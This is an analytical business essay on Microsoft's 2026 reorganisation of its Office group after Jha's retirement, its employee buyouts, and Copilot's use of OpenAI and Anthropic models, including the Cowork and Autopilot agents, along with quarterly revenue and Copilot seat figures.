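Microsoft announced a voluntary retirement programme on 23 April. US employees qualified if their age and years of service added up to at least 70, so a 50-year-old with 20 years at the company could apply. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026), about 7% of US staff, or roughly 8,750 people, met the condition, and Microsoft had never offered buyouts on this scale. Washington Examiner's *Microsoft offers early retirement buyout as company invests heavily in AI* adds that the programme excluded staff on sales incentive plans and gave other eligible employees 30 days to decide after they received the details on 7 May.

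Jha had announced his own retirement six weeks before the programme. Warren noted that many people in the Windows and Office organisations would qualify, which is likely given the age of those products. Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, wrote in *The latest in our company transformation* that more than 30% of those eligible accepted. She gave no breakdown by product, so the number who left Office is unknown.

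Coleman's memo of 6 July was mainly about layoffs. Microsoft was cutting about 4,800 jobs, or 2.1% of its workforce, mostly in its commercial business and Xbox. Jha had left his post less than a week earlier, but he had not run either organisation. Coleman attributed the cuts to changes in technology and customer needs. She wrote that AI was not replacing the people being laid off, but that it was automating some of the tasks employees do.

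In October Microsoft made a much broader offer, allowing about 60,000 employees in the US, the UK, Canada and India to apply to leave with a payment. Those who accepted would go on 31 December. *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer* (Millward, 2026) reported that 27% of the workforce was eligible. The offer was open up to level 70 in Microsoft's grading system, which includes some senior leaders, but sales teams and some engineering organisations were not taking part. Coleman did not name the engineering organisations, so it is unclear how much of Office was included.

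Millward estimated that 18,000 people would leave if the same share accepted as in the spring, but the real number could easily be lower. The spring programme was for people with long service, many of whom may already have been thinking about retirement. Stan (2026) reports in *Microsoft buyouts* that the October package was worth the same as Microsoft's standard severance. Someone in mid-career has more to lose by taking it.

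Money explains these programmes better than any one executive's retirement does. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*, connected the October offer with Microsoft's efforts to cut costs while it spent billions on AI data centres. Millward cited the investment bank KeyBanc, which thought the company was protecting its profit margins. The programmes could still make the handover in Office harder, since experienced people may have left while their managers were changing.

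### Did Microsoft keep changes to a minimum?

In their March messages, Jha and Nadella presented an orderly handover, and Jha wrote that the intent was "to minimize changes". By October, five of the seven parts in the table had a different top executive. Teams had changed hands twice in five months. Only the Windows and Surface teams and Lamanna's original business kept the same top executive.

Microsoft changed who ran what more than it had to. Jha had not included Teper among Nadella's future direct reports, so Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive needed a new place in the structure. But Microsoft chose to split them up, to take Microsoft 365 Core away from Clarke, who was already one of the four successors, and to give the visible side of Copilot to Andreou.

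Jha may have meant only that Microsoft would announce the top-level appointments first and have everything ready for the start of the fiscal year. Microsoft met that timetable with weeks to spare. There was also more continuity one level down. Chauhan was already responsible for product, design and engineering in the main Office applications in March, and Ye had spent about six years as a corporate vice president working on Teams. An engineer working on Excel may well have had the same immediate manager all year.

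The October changes are harder to reconcile with Jha's aim. They came three months into the new fiscal year, by which point he had wanted the group "ready to run", and removed one of the four people he had named.

### AI strategy or a failed succession?

Nadella said he made the March reorganisation because agents were increasingly working across several applications, and he wanted team boundaries to follow the design of the system. By that reasoning, he would have moved SharePoint, Microsoft 365 Core and the Copilot platform together even if Jha had stayed.

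The timing supports him, because he had used much the same argument in June 2025, nine months before Jha announced his retirement, when he brought Lamanna's unit into Jha's group. The March changes also reached well beyond that group. They moved Suleyman, which wasn't necessary to replace Jha. Microsoft had also been reorganising Copilot for years. The consultancy SAMexpert counted five restructurings between September 2023 and March 2026. That count is generous, because it includes the launch of a brand name and the hiring of an executive, but the changes of March 2024, June 2025 and March 2026 were all substantial.

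Andreou told Fortune that plans for the next six to twelve months no longer really exist as they once did, because the technology moves so quickly. He was talking about products, but if Microsoft keeps changing its products, it will probably have to keep reassigning the people who build them.

There are good reasons not to fully accept this explanation. A chief executive can describe almost any reorganisation as strategy, and Nadella had little reason to admit that a succession plan had gone wrong. He also knew his AI strategy when he and Jha chose the successors, so if agents required Office, Teams and the platform beneath them to be under one person, he could have arranged that in March. The pace of reorganisation also increased after Jha's announcement, with three rounds of changes in less than seven months.

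Roslansky's exit ended one of the four appointments and is the best evidence of a flaw in the plan. Nadella and Jha knew in March that he had spent most of his career at LinkedIn in California, but they still chose him to run Office. By October he had concluded that the job required him to be in Redmond every day. Nadella and Jha may have underestimated the problem of distance, or the job may have changed after the spring, when Roslansky gained Teams and Microsoft began to rebuild Office around Copilot. His phrase about "the next phase" of the work fits the second explanation.

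Nadella already had a replacement in Lamanna, who reported to him, ran the infrastructure that Office depends on, and could take over Chauhan's and Ye's teams at once. If the succession had failed badly, Microsoft would more likely have left the post empty or hired someone from outside. AI strategy is a good explanation for the changes in March and May, and for Nadella's choice to give Office to Lamanna after Roslansky decided to leave, but it doesn't seem to me to explain Roslansky's decision.

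The result looks more like Jha's old job without Windows than the division made in March. One executive again had authority over Office, Teams and the services beneath them, and could settle disputes between them. The exception was Copilot, whose leadership was still shared in October, as Niiranen noted. The press had given two people credit for repairing it. The Information ran a headline saying that Lamanna had fixed Copilot, while Constantin wrote about Nadella trusting Andreou to fix it. When Nadella presented Copilot as the new "OS for work" at Microsoft's Ignite conference in November (Kelly, 2026, *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'*), its two main leaders had no common manager except him.

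## How Microsoft Office uses and competes with OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic make the main models behind Microsoft 365 Copilot, and both sell their own tools to the businesses that use Office. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, has committed to investing in Anthropic, and rents computing power to both. It is also developing its own models, which could replace some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Novet had this situation in mind when calling Jha's exit a significant loss.

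### One request through Copilot

Suppose a sales manager opens Word and asks Copilot for a two-page summary of the contract talks with a customer, based on last month's emails. A language model could not do this alone because it doesn't have the emails, so Copilot has to find them first.

Copilot draws on a company's emails, files, chats and calendars in Microsoft 365 through Microsoft Graph, the interface that gives software access to them. According to Microsoft's technical documentation, it retrieves only what the person asking already has permission to open. A confidential pay spreadsheet therefore stays out of a manager's summary unless the manager has access to it. Copilot can also use the web and attached files, according to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*. Microsoft calls this whole step grounding.

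Copilot then adds the retrieved text to the manager's request and sends everything to the model, which writes a draft. Before the manager sees it, Copilot may look up more material in Graph. It also runs safety, security and privacy checks and generates any commands Word needs to carry out, according to another Microsoft guide. Word then displays the draft, and Copilot saves the exchange in the manager's chat history.

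Microsoft owns almost everything in this chain, including Word, the email system, the search, the permissions and the final checks, but it gets the model from another company. Because each request includes the relevant text, Microsoft can switch models without moving the customer's files or rewriting Word. Its engineers still have to test each new model, since two models can respond quite differently to the same instructions.

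### Who chooses the model

Microsoft originally built all of Copilot around OpenAI's GPT models, which were still the default in June 2026. That month, *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude* (Berry, 2026) listed the places where Copilot also used Claude. Berry is an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. Opus is a larger Claude model than Sonnet.

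| Feature | What it does | Models in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | Answers questions and drafts text | GPT by default; users can pick Claude Opus |
| Researcher | Writes long reports from work files and the web | GPT and Claude Opus together by default |
| Agentic editing in Excel and PowerPoint | Makes changes to a file in several steps | Users can pick Claude Opus |
| Copilot Studio | Lets businesses build their own agents | The builder picks from GPT, Claude and others |
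| AI in SharePoint | Works with a company's stored files | Claude, with no choice |
| Copilot Cowork | Carries out long tasks | Claude; GPT as an early-access option from 16 June |

A customer's administrator can switch Claude off, but Berry warned that doing so disables Cowork and the SharePoint features. A separate switch controls Claude in Excel, PowerPoint and Word. Berry also found that users could not always tell which model a feature was using.

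Microsoft would like most people to buy Copilot and let the company keep up with the models. Jared Spataro, who runs marketing for its workplace AI, said in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI* (Kahn, 2026) that "every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill". Berry agreed with much of this reasoning but concluded that as models become more alike, people gain less from choosing between them, and a business that avoids depending on OpenAI or Anthropic ends up depending on Microsoft.

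Microsoft has kept adding models. Between 27 April and 11 November 2026, it announced six versions of Claude and five of GPT on its Copilot roadmap. The most recent was Claude Fable 5.2, on 11 November.

### The agreements with OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have been partners since 2019. They signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. They amended it six months later. The table compares the terms Microsoft (2025) published on 28 October with those Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April.

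| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | About 27%, worth about $135 billion | Still a major shareholder; no new figure |
| Cloud purchases | OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | No change announced |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until 2032, and exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API products only on Azure until AGI; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, though they normally launch first on Azure |
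| Revenue sharing | Continues until an expert panel confirms AGI | Microsoft stops paying OpenAI; OpenAI pays Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. An API lets one company's software use another company's model directly. Based on Microsoft's figures for its stake, OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025.

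The most important term for Office is the licence, which lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models in its products until 2032. It covers the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. A dispute between the two companies would therefore not quickly remove GPT from Word. Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end earlier, in 2030 or when the panel confirms AGI, whichever comes first.

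The April amendment ended Microsoft's exclusive position. OpenAI can now offer the same models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, and a company that makes a rival to Office can build on them there. In exchange, Microsoft got more predictable finances. It no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on anyone's judgment about AGI. Microsoft has not published the percentage or the cap for these payments, so outsiders can't calculate their value from the announcement.

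The October agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Three weeks later it announced its deal with Anthropic.

### The agreements with Anthropic

Microsoft added Claude to Copilot before that deal. On 24 September 2025, Lamanna announced that customers could use Claude in Researcher and Copilot Studio, which Microsoft (2025) called an expansion of model choice. Customers had to opt in, and Copilot then sent their requests to systems outside Microsoft's control, under Anthropic's terms of service. Many corporate legal departments would have wanted to review those terms first.

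The larger agreement followed on 18 November. According to Anthropic (2025), the company committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure and contracting for up to one gigawatt more. Microsoft committed to investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chip maker NVIDIA committed to investing up to $10 billion. Microsoft also committed to keeping Claude in Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Copilot Studio.

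Anthropic has promised to spend $30 billion on Azure, six times the most Microsoft would invest in Anthropic. Microsoft would get some of its investment back as payment for computing. But neither company said over how many years Anthropic would spend the money, so the total is of little use for estimating Azure's income in any one year.

Microsoft has less control over Claude than over GPT. The announcement described access to Claude but no licence to the model weights and no end date comparable to 2032. Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Nadella reassured OpenAI that it "remains a critical partnership for Microsoft", as Technology Record's *Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic reveal major AI partnerships* reported.

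On 7 January 2026 Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft could then apply its own data protection terms and copyright commitment to the use of Claude, and it turned Claude on by default for most businesses. Berry wrote in June that Copilot still sent the data outside Azure, to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mostly in the United States.

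That was a serious obstacle in Europe, where Microsoft promises business customers that it will process their data within what it calls the EU Data Boundary. Claude was outside that boundary, and Microsoft left it off by default in the EU and the UK for most of 2026. On 5 November, Lamanna announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) that Claude would move inside. Microsoft plans to turn it on from 9 December unless an administrator has disabled the setting, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026). Constantin's *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (2026) reports the same date for British customers.

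In about fifteen months, Claude will have gone from an optional extra offered under another company's terms to a standard part of Copilot in most of Microsoft's large markets.

### Copilot Cowork

Ordinary Copilot answers a question or edits a document, while Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft announced on 9 March 2026, carries out longer tasks. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork* gives the example of an overfull calendar. Cowork reads the user's Outlook schedule, asks what matters most that week, suggests which meetings to decline or move, and makes the changes once the user approves them.

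For a bigger task, such as preparing for a customer meeting, Cowork writes a plan and works through it in the background. It might collect figures from emails and files, prepare a slide deck and a briefing document, and reserve time in the calendar. The user can check progress, change the plan or stop the work. Cowork runs in Microsoft's cloud, so it keeps working after the user closes their laptop.

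Microsoft bought more from Anthropic for Cowork than it had for Copilot Chat. Spataro told Kahn that Copilot Cowork used Claude and the "agentic harness" from Anthropic's Claude Cowork. A harness is the software around a model that lets it use other programs and limits what it may do. Microsoft normally builds the harness itself, but for Cowork it added the connection to company data, the permissions and the audit records to Anthropic's.

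Microsoft soon began to reduce this dependence. Cowork went on general sale on 16 June, still running on Claude, but customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, could choose GPT-5.5 instead. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft’s Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing*, noted that the product would no longer rely solely on Anthropic. In *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026), Microsoft also promised Cowork 1, a model it was adapting for everyday tasks at a much lower cost. It did not say which model it had started from. Cowork 1 was due within weeks, but Microsoft's roadmap lists no separate launch for it up to 17 November.

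Microsoft also changed how it charges for Cowork. Spataro had said in March that customers wanted to pay per user. By June, customers needed a Copilot seat for each Cowork user and also paid for each task in credits, at one cent per credit. The number of credits depends on the model, the amount of data Cowork retrieves, the tools it uses and how long it runs. This made sense because an agent that works for an hour can use far more computing than a short chat, and a fixed monthly fee would lose money on the heaviest users.

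### The rival tools

Anthropic's Claude Cowork is both the product behind Microsoft's Copilot Cowork and its most direct rival. Neowin's *Microsoft's new Copilot Cowork moves beyond chat to execute real-world tasks* describes Claude Cowork as running on the user's Windows or Mac computer, where it can work with local files. ITPro's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork tool is coming to Microsoft Copilot* gives managing files and sending emails as examples of what it can do.

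Spataro called Claude Cowork "a fantastic tool" but said it had limitations for large companies because it lacked access to business data in the cloud and raised security concerns when many employees used it. The first objection soon weakened. In June, Microsoft compared the two products using a connector that lets Claude Cowork reach data in Microsoft 365. A business can therefore keep its email and files with Microsoft and buy the assistant from Anthropic. That may threaten Copilot more than a complete replacement for Office would, because the customer does not have to move anything.

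OpenAI competes with Microsoft for the same budgets. It has sold a business version of ChatGPT since 2023, and in July 2025 it released an agent that could produce spreadsheets and slide presentations. Kahn said OpenAI and Anthropic were increasingly pursuing Microsoft's traditional customers, despite the billions they had received from it.

Little independent evidence shows which assistant works best in Office. In November, Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Microsoft-Daten* that Claude fell short of Copilot in Word, Excel and Outlook, according to Microsoft's own data. Microsoft has an interest in that result. Copilot can also run Claude, so much of any real gap probably comes from something other than the model, such as Copilot's closer connection to the customer's files.

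Microsoft is also trying to compete with its suppliers' models. It began publicly testing its own language model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025, and Suleyman promised Microsoft employees in March 2026 that later models would include versions adapted for business use. But so far, the documented model choices in Copilot are mostly Claude and GPT. If Suleyman succeeds, Microsoft could use its own models for routine requests and pay for Claude only on harder ones.

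### The September 2026 overhaul

On 25 September, almost three months after Jha left his post, Microsoft announced a new version of Copilot with three main parts. *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026) explains what each does.

- Home is the starting screen, where a user can ask a question or hand a task to Cowork. Microsoft plans to have Copilot decide by itself whether a request needs Chat, Cowork or Code.
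- Code turns a written description into a working program, such as a dashboard or a small internal application. It uses the technology behind GitHub Copilot.
- Autopilot is an agent that keeps working without new instructions. A user gives it a name, a role and a goal, and it can then watch a Teams channel, follow up on messages or repeat a task every week.

Autopilot is a revised version of Scout, an agent that Microsoft introduced on 2 June, while Jha still ran the group, so part of the overhaul began under him. In October Microsoft also let users create and edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files inside Copilot, reversing the old arrangement in which each Office application had an assistant inside it. By 17 November, Autopilot was reaching eligible customers in the Frontier programme.

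The overhaul made Copilot a much closer competitor to Claude and ChatGPT, where people also start with a request and let the software produce the file. Constantin (2026) called the result a "super app" in *‘A new OS for work’: Microsoft’s Copilot super app adds Autopilot*. Millward reported that Nadella said in October that Copilot should span "every model, every form factor, and every task". If people start all their work in Copilot, they may care less about whose model it uses, which would strengthen Microsoft's position in negotiations with OpenAI and Anthropic.

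The new features also extended billing by use. Millward reported that it applies to all three parts, and that from 2 November Microsoft would turn it on by default for eligible services in the Copilot licence for small and medium-sized businesses. Chris Regan, whose firm B&R Business Solutions sells Microsoft products, told Millward that most of his customers still stayed within what their licences included, but that others kept asking to raise their spending limits, some only a week into the month. This is a small sample, but it shows why a business might find its Copilot bill hard to predict.

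### A worked example: Claude from Microsoft or from Anthropic

A firm that likes Claude and has Microsoft 365 for all 100 of its employees can get Claude in Copilot or directly from Anthropic.

In March 2026 the list price of Copilot was $30 per user per month, including Claude in Chat, Researcher and the Office applications. A firm with 100 users would pay $3,000 a month. If those users averaged 1,000 credits a month each in Cowork, the firm would pay another $10 per user, or $1,000. Microsoft would collect the full $4,000. It presumably pays Anthropic for the use of Claude, but neither company has published the rate, so outsiders cannot calculate Microsoft's profit.

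Microsoft receives the same $30 seat fee whether an employee uses GPT or Claude, but its costs probably differ. It licenses GPT, runs it in its own data centres and no longer shares revenue with OpenAI, whereas Claude is a service from another company. Berry thought that a second supplier probably raised Microsoft's costs and that customers might eventually pay through higher or less predictable prices. The likely difference in cost also helps to explain why Microsoft wanted Cowork 1.

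Now suppose the firm subscribes to Claude directly, at a made-up price of $40 per person. Anthropic collects the $4,000. Microsoft loses the Copilot income but keeps the Microsoft 365 subscription, because the employees still need Outlook, Word and file storage. Microsoft may also recover a little through Azure, where Anthropic has promised to spend $30 billion, and through any rise in the value of its investment in Anthropic.

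At these prices, Copilot is cheaper than the Anthropic plan for an employee who uses fewer than 1,000 Cowork credits a month and more expensive for one who uses more. The comparison changes if the Anthropic plan has usage limits that heavy users would exceed.

Microsoft's own test appears to favour Copilot more strongly. Microsoft ran 12 prompts a total of 125 times in Copilot Cowork and Claude Cowork, using Claude Opus 4.8 in both, and calculated that Copilot Cowork cost 30–40% less per prompt. But it priced Claude Cowork at Anthropic's API rates, which depend on how much text the model reads and writes, rather than at the flat monthly fee a subscriber might pay. It also left out the $30 monthly fee for the seat that every Copilot Cowork user needs. If a task costs $1 with Claude Cowork and 65 cents with Copilot Cowork, an employee has to run about 86 tasks a month before the savings cover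 the seat. The seat has other uses, though, and a firm that already pays for Copilot can ignore its price.

Microsoft would probably rather lose a business customer to OpenAI than to Anthropic. It owned about 27% of OpenAI as of October 2025 and receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until the payments reach a cap. It has announced no revenue share with Anthropic.

### Who decided what

Nadella and other senior executives outside Jha's group appear to have made the largest decisions. The OpenAI agreements cover a shareholding, cloud contracts and legal rights for the whole company, which are far beyond the authority of the head of Office. Nadella presented the Anthropic deal with Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang, the chief executives of Anthropic and NVIDIA. Kevin Scott was responsible for AI partnerships, and none of the announcements mentions Jha.

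Jha's group had more influence over how customers used the models. Lamanna had worked for Jha for less than four months when he announced Claude in Copilot, and still worked for Jha when CRN named Lamanna among the presenters of Copilot Cowork. Someone in the group had to decide that Researcher would get Claude before Word did and that Cowork would use Anthropic's harness. Nadella publicly supported the multi-model policy, as in ITPro's *Satya Nadella says “our multi-model approach goes beyond choice’*, but he probably did not decide each of those details.

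How much Jha decided himself is less clear. His authority over Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and Excel may have helped, since Cowork had to work with all of them. But there is no public account of him negotiating with Anthropic, choosing Claude for Cowork or settling an argument about it. Lamanna's public connection to both decisions is much clearer.

The months after the handover offer limited evidence about whether the relationship depended on Jha. Of the eleven models Microsoft has listed since late April, eight arrived after 1 July, including five from Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing new models quickly, which explains much of the count, but it does show that Microsoft could still put their models into Copilot without him. The European agreement is better evidence because Microsoft and Anthropic had to solve a problem that had existed since Claude first became a standard part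 of Copilot. Lamanna announced the solution four months after Jha left his post.

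## Sales and use of Office and Copilot before and after he left

Excluding currency and accounting effects, Microsoft's business sales of Microsoft 365 grew faster in the first quarter after Jha left his post than in any of the previous three. Sales of Windows and devices fell by more than a fifth. These results are weak evidence of how his successors performed, because Microsoft changed what it counts as Microsoft 365 business revenue in September, and the PC market explains most of the fall in Windows sales.

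### Four quarters of results

The table runs from the December 2025 quarter, the last full one before Jha announced his retirement, to the September 2026 quarter, the first without him. He made the announcement near the end of the March quarter and stayed in charge through the end of the June quarter. The December results are from Microsoft (2026), presented on 28 January, and the September results are from Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, published on 28 October. Each percentage is a change from the same quarter a year earlier.

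| Quarter ending | Microsoft 365 business cloud revenue | The same at constant exchange rates | Paid business seats | Paid Copilot seats | Windows and devices revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | +17% | +14% | +6% | 15 million | +1% |
| March 2026 | +19% | +15% | +6% | Over 20 million | −2% |
| June 2026 | +14% | +14% (16% adjusted) | +6% | Over 30 million | −7% |
| September 2026 | +17% | +18% (19% adjusted) | +5% | Not disclosed | −22% |

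The first column of growth rates is misleading on its own because it includes the effect of exchange rates. Microsoft sells a lot abroad, so a weaker dollar makes the same foreign sales worth more dollars. This added four points to growth in the March quarter.

The adjusted figures remove an accounting effect. Microsoft spreads most subscription income over the length of a contract, but it can record part of some contracts immediately. This raised revenue in the June 2025 quarter by about 2%, which made growth a year later look lower. For example, if revenue would normally have been 100 but was 102, growth of 14% would bring it to about 116, which is 16% above the normal level. Microsoft made a similar one-point adjustment for September.

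The most comparable growth rates are therefore 14%, 15%, 16% and 19%. Growth was already speeding up while Jha ran the group.

### What changed in September

The last of those four figures is not fully comparable with the others because on 2 September Microsoft replaced the three divisions it had used in its accounts since 2015 with two. According to *Microsoft FY27 Reporting Shakeup Raises Transparency Questions* (Anderson, 2026), Agents and Infra includes Azure, Microsoft 365, Dynamics 365 and part of LinkedIn. Devices and Consumer includes Windows, Xbox, search and advertising, and LinkedIn's marketing products and premium subscriptions. Jha's old group is now split between the two.

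Microsoft also moved products between revenue lines, taking GitHub's cloud services and Security Copilot out of Azure, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure*. In October, chief financial officer Amy Hood named GitHub Copilot as the main reason Microsoft 365 business revenue had beaten expectations (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Three months earlier, she had named it as a reason for Azure's growth.

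Jha never ran GitHub Copilot, whose revenue was rising quickly after it began charging by use in June. In July, Hood had forecast adjusted growth of about 16% for Microsoft 365 under the old definition. The result was 19%, but some of the difference must come from the new definition or from GitHub Copilot's good quarter. Microsoft's results don't separate these effects from the growth of Office itself.

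### Checking the starting figures

In his March article for CNBC, Novet reported 17% growth for the December quarter, which matches Microsoft's figure. He also put Microsoft 365 for businesses at over 30% of Microsoft's sales, and Windows and devices at under 6%. Microsoft gave no dollar amount for either on its January call, but both shares are plausible. Microsoft 365 was in a division with LinkedIn, Dynamics 365 and consumer subscriptions that brought in $34.1 billion, or 42% of the company's $81.3 billion revenue. GeekWire's figures for an earlier period work out to a 31% share for Microsoft 365. Windows was in a division with Xbox and search advertising that brought in 18% of revenue.

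Using Novet's shares as a rough guide, the 22% fall in Windows and devices cost Microsoft about $1 billion in the September quarter, while the 17% growth in Microsoft 365 brought in about $4 billion.

### More money from each seat

Subscription revenue can grow because Microsoft sells more seats or because it earns more from each one. In the December quarter, revenue was 14% higher than a year earlier at constant exchange rates and the number of seats was 6% higher, so revenue per seat had grown by about 7.5% (1.14 ÷ 1.06). The same calculation gives about 8.5% for the March quarter, 9.5% for June and 13% for September, though the September figure includes GitHub Copilot.

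So most of the growth came from persuading existing customers to pay more, mainly for Copilot and E5, a more expensive subscription with extra security features. The new seats were mostly for small businesses and frontline workers, such as shop staff, whose subscriptions bring in less.

Seat growth slowed from 6% to 5% in the September quarter, the one sign of weakness in Office that first appeared after Jha left. Hood blamed "weaker sales execution" in E3, the version below E5, and in products that Microsoft sells separately. She said the company was still adjusting how it sells, now that customers can choose between ordinary seats, premium packages and charges based on use, and she expected some improvement by December.

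A separate organisation sold the products that Jha's group built, and it had just been through the July layoffs. Hood did not connect the weak sales with the layoffs, but the layoffs are at least as likely a cause as the change in engineering leadership.

### Windows and Dynamics

In January, Hood expected revenue from Windows and devices to fall by more than 10% in the March quarter. The Windows part of that revenue comes mainly from licence fees that PC makers pay. Revenue fell by only 2% because PC makers were buying ahead of a rise in memory prices, as Microsoft (2026) explained in April. They kept building up stocks in the June quarter.

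The September figures were weak partly because those earlier quarters had been good. PC makers used up some of their stocks, fewer people bought PCs, and in the same quarter of 2025 many customers had been replacing machines before Microsoft ended support for Windows 10. Licence revenue fell by 27%, more than Microsoft expected, although the fall in total Windows and devices revenue was close to its July forecast of a percentage in the low twenties. Microsoft expects a fall of around 35% in the December 2026 quarter. Davuluri ran Windows and Surface both before and after Jha's exit, so a change of manager is unlikely to explain the fall.

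Revenue growth at Dynamics 365, Lamanna's line of business software, slowed earlier. At constant exchange rates, revenue grew by 17% in both the December and March quarters, then by 12% in the June quarter. In April Hood mentioned weaker renewals, as customers divided their spending between seats and charges based on use. In July she said sales of customer management software were taking longer to close. Lamanna was in charge throughout, and Jha was still his manager. Microsoft no longer publishes a separate growth rate for Dynamics. It now combines Dynamics with LinkedIn's recruitment products, and the combined line grew by 10% in the September quarter.

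### How much Copilot could bring in

Microsoft first published the number of paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats, 15 million, in January 2026, more than two years after the product went on sale. *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) pointed out that this figure excluded consumer subscriptions and employees who used the basic Copilot Chat without a Copilot seat. The number of paid seats then doubled in six months.

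At the list price of $30 a month per seat, 15 million seats would bring in $5.4 billion a year, but few large customers pay full price. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported in April that many were getting 20–40% off, which would mean $18–24 a month.

| End of quarter | Copilot seats | Share of business seats | Yearly revenue at list price | Yearly revenue with 20–40% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
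| December 2025 | 15 million | 3.3% | $5.4 billion | $3.2–4.3 billion |
| March 2026 | 20 million | About 4.4% | $7.2 billion | $4.3–5.8 billion |
| June 2026 | 30 million | About 6.5% | $10.8 billion | $6.5–8.6 billion |

The share for December comes from Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026). Microsoft has not published a total for business seats since then, so the other two shares are estimates based on the assumption that the total kept growing by 6% a year. Microsoft rounds its Copilot totals down, so the true figures could be slightly higher.

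The list-price column is best read as a rough upper limit on revenue from seats. That limit, $10.8 billion a year, is only about 3% of the $331 billion Microsoft earned in the year to June 2026, but roughly a tenth of what companies pay for Microsoft 365, Jha's old business. Copilot was therefore too small to decide Microsoft's results, though it could affect the growth of Office.

Microsoft added about 10 million seats between the end of March and the end of June, while Jha was still in his post. A seat sold in June brings in very little that quarter and a full three months' income in the next. At $18–30 a month, 10 million seats are worth $540–900 million a quarter, enough to add roughly two to four percentage points to the yearly growth of Microsoft 365. This timing matters for judging Jha because much of that income would have arrived after 1 July, under his successors.

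Microsoft's forecast suggests the real effect was smaller. Hood knew about the new seats in July and still expected growth to stay at about 16%. Discounts may have been deep, some customers may have started paying later, or growth in the rest of Microsoft 365 may have been slowing. She did say that cheaper seats for small businesses and frontline workers would hold growth back a little.

Many of the largest buyers are consultancies. Accenture had over 740,000 seats by April, nearly 4% of the total at the time, and KPMG, Infosys, Wipro and Tata Consultancy Services also bought large numbers. These firms advise other companies on technology, so they have a reason to buy Copilot beyond the time it saves their own staff. Their orders are therefore weaker evidence that an ordinary manufacturer or bank would want Copilot for all its employees.

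### The missing number for September

Microsoft did not publish a Copilot seat total for the September quarter. Millward (2026) noted in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the company concentrated on revenue and usage instead. The omission is inconvenient because this was the first quarter without Jha, and the total had just become a useful measure of Copilot's performance.

Companies like to publish numbers that are rising fast, so the omission makes it less likely that Microsoft had another quarter with 10 million new seats. A less worrying explanation is that Microsoft now also charges credits for longer tasks, and the number of seats doesn't include that income. Hood said that growth in Copilot revenue had accelerated across Microsoft 365, GitHub and security, though she gave no figure for Microsoft 365 alone.

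Credits could eventually matter as much as seats. Microsoft postponed default usage-based billing for small and medium-sized businesses from 2 November to 1 December, and set an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. At one cent per credit, an employee who reaches the limit costs the business $40 a month on top of the seat. But resellers can set the limit to zero, and Hood expected office customers to accept usage-based billing more slowly than programmers had.

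### The $99 subscription

On 9 March 2026 Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 E7, a subscription that costs $99 per user per month. It combines four products:

- E5, which includes the Office applications, email, Teams and advanced security
- Microsoft 365 Copilot
- Entra, which controls who can sign in to a company's systems and what they can reach
- Agent 365, which lets a company register its AI agents, watch what they do and limit their access

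Copilot alone has a list price of $30, so a customer in effect pays $69 for the other three. A company that buys Copilot as an add-on can start with a few hundred employees and see whether they use it. With E7, everyone who gets the package gets Copilot, even if their employer mainly wanted the security or the controls on agents. E7 should therefore raise the number of Copilot seats faster than the number of people who use Copilot.

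On the July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported that hundreds of large customers had bought millions of seats within two months of the launch. The accounting firm EY bought the most, with 400,000. By October thousands of customers had bought E7, but Hood still described the number of paid seats only as "millions", so it is unclear how much that number had grown.

Two million seats would be worth about $2.4 billion a year at list price. Microsoft's extra income would be much lower, because most of these customers were presumably paying for E3 or E5 already, and a customer as large as EY can expect a discount.

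It is hard to say who deserves credit for E7's success. Microsoft designed it while Jha ran most of the products in it, but Entra came from the security organisation and the sales staff reported to someone else. Nearly all the income from E7 will arrive after his departure.

### Do people use it?

A company can pay for Copilot seats that its employees don't use, so usage is a better test of the product than sales. Microsoft's figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. In July Nadella said that satisfaction scores had doubled over the previous three quarters, Jha's last three in the job. The scores rose by almost another 20% in the September quarter. The number of daily users rose by nearly 50% that quarter, to more than five times the number a year earlier.

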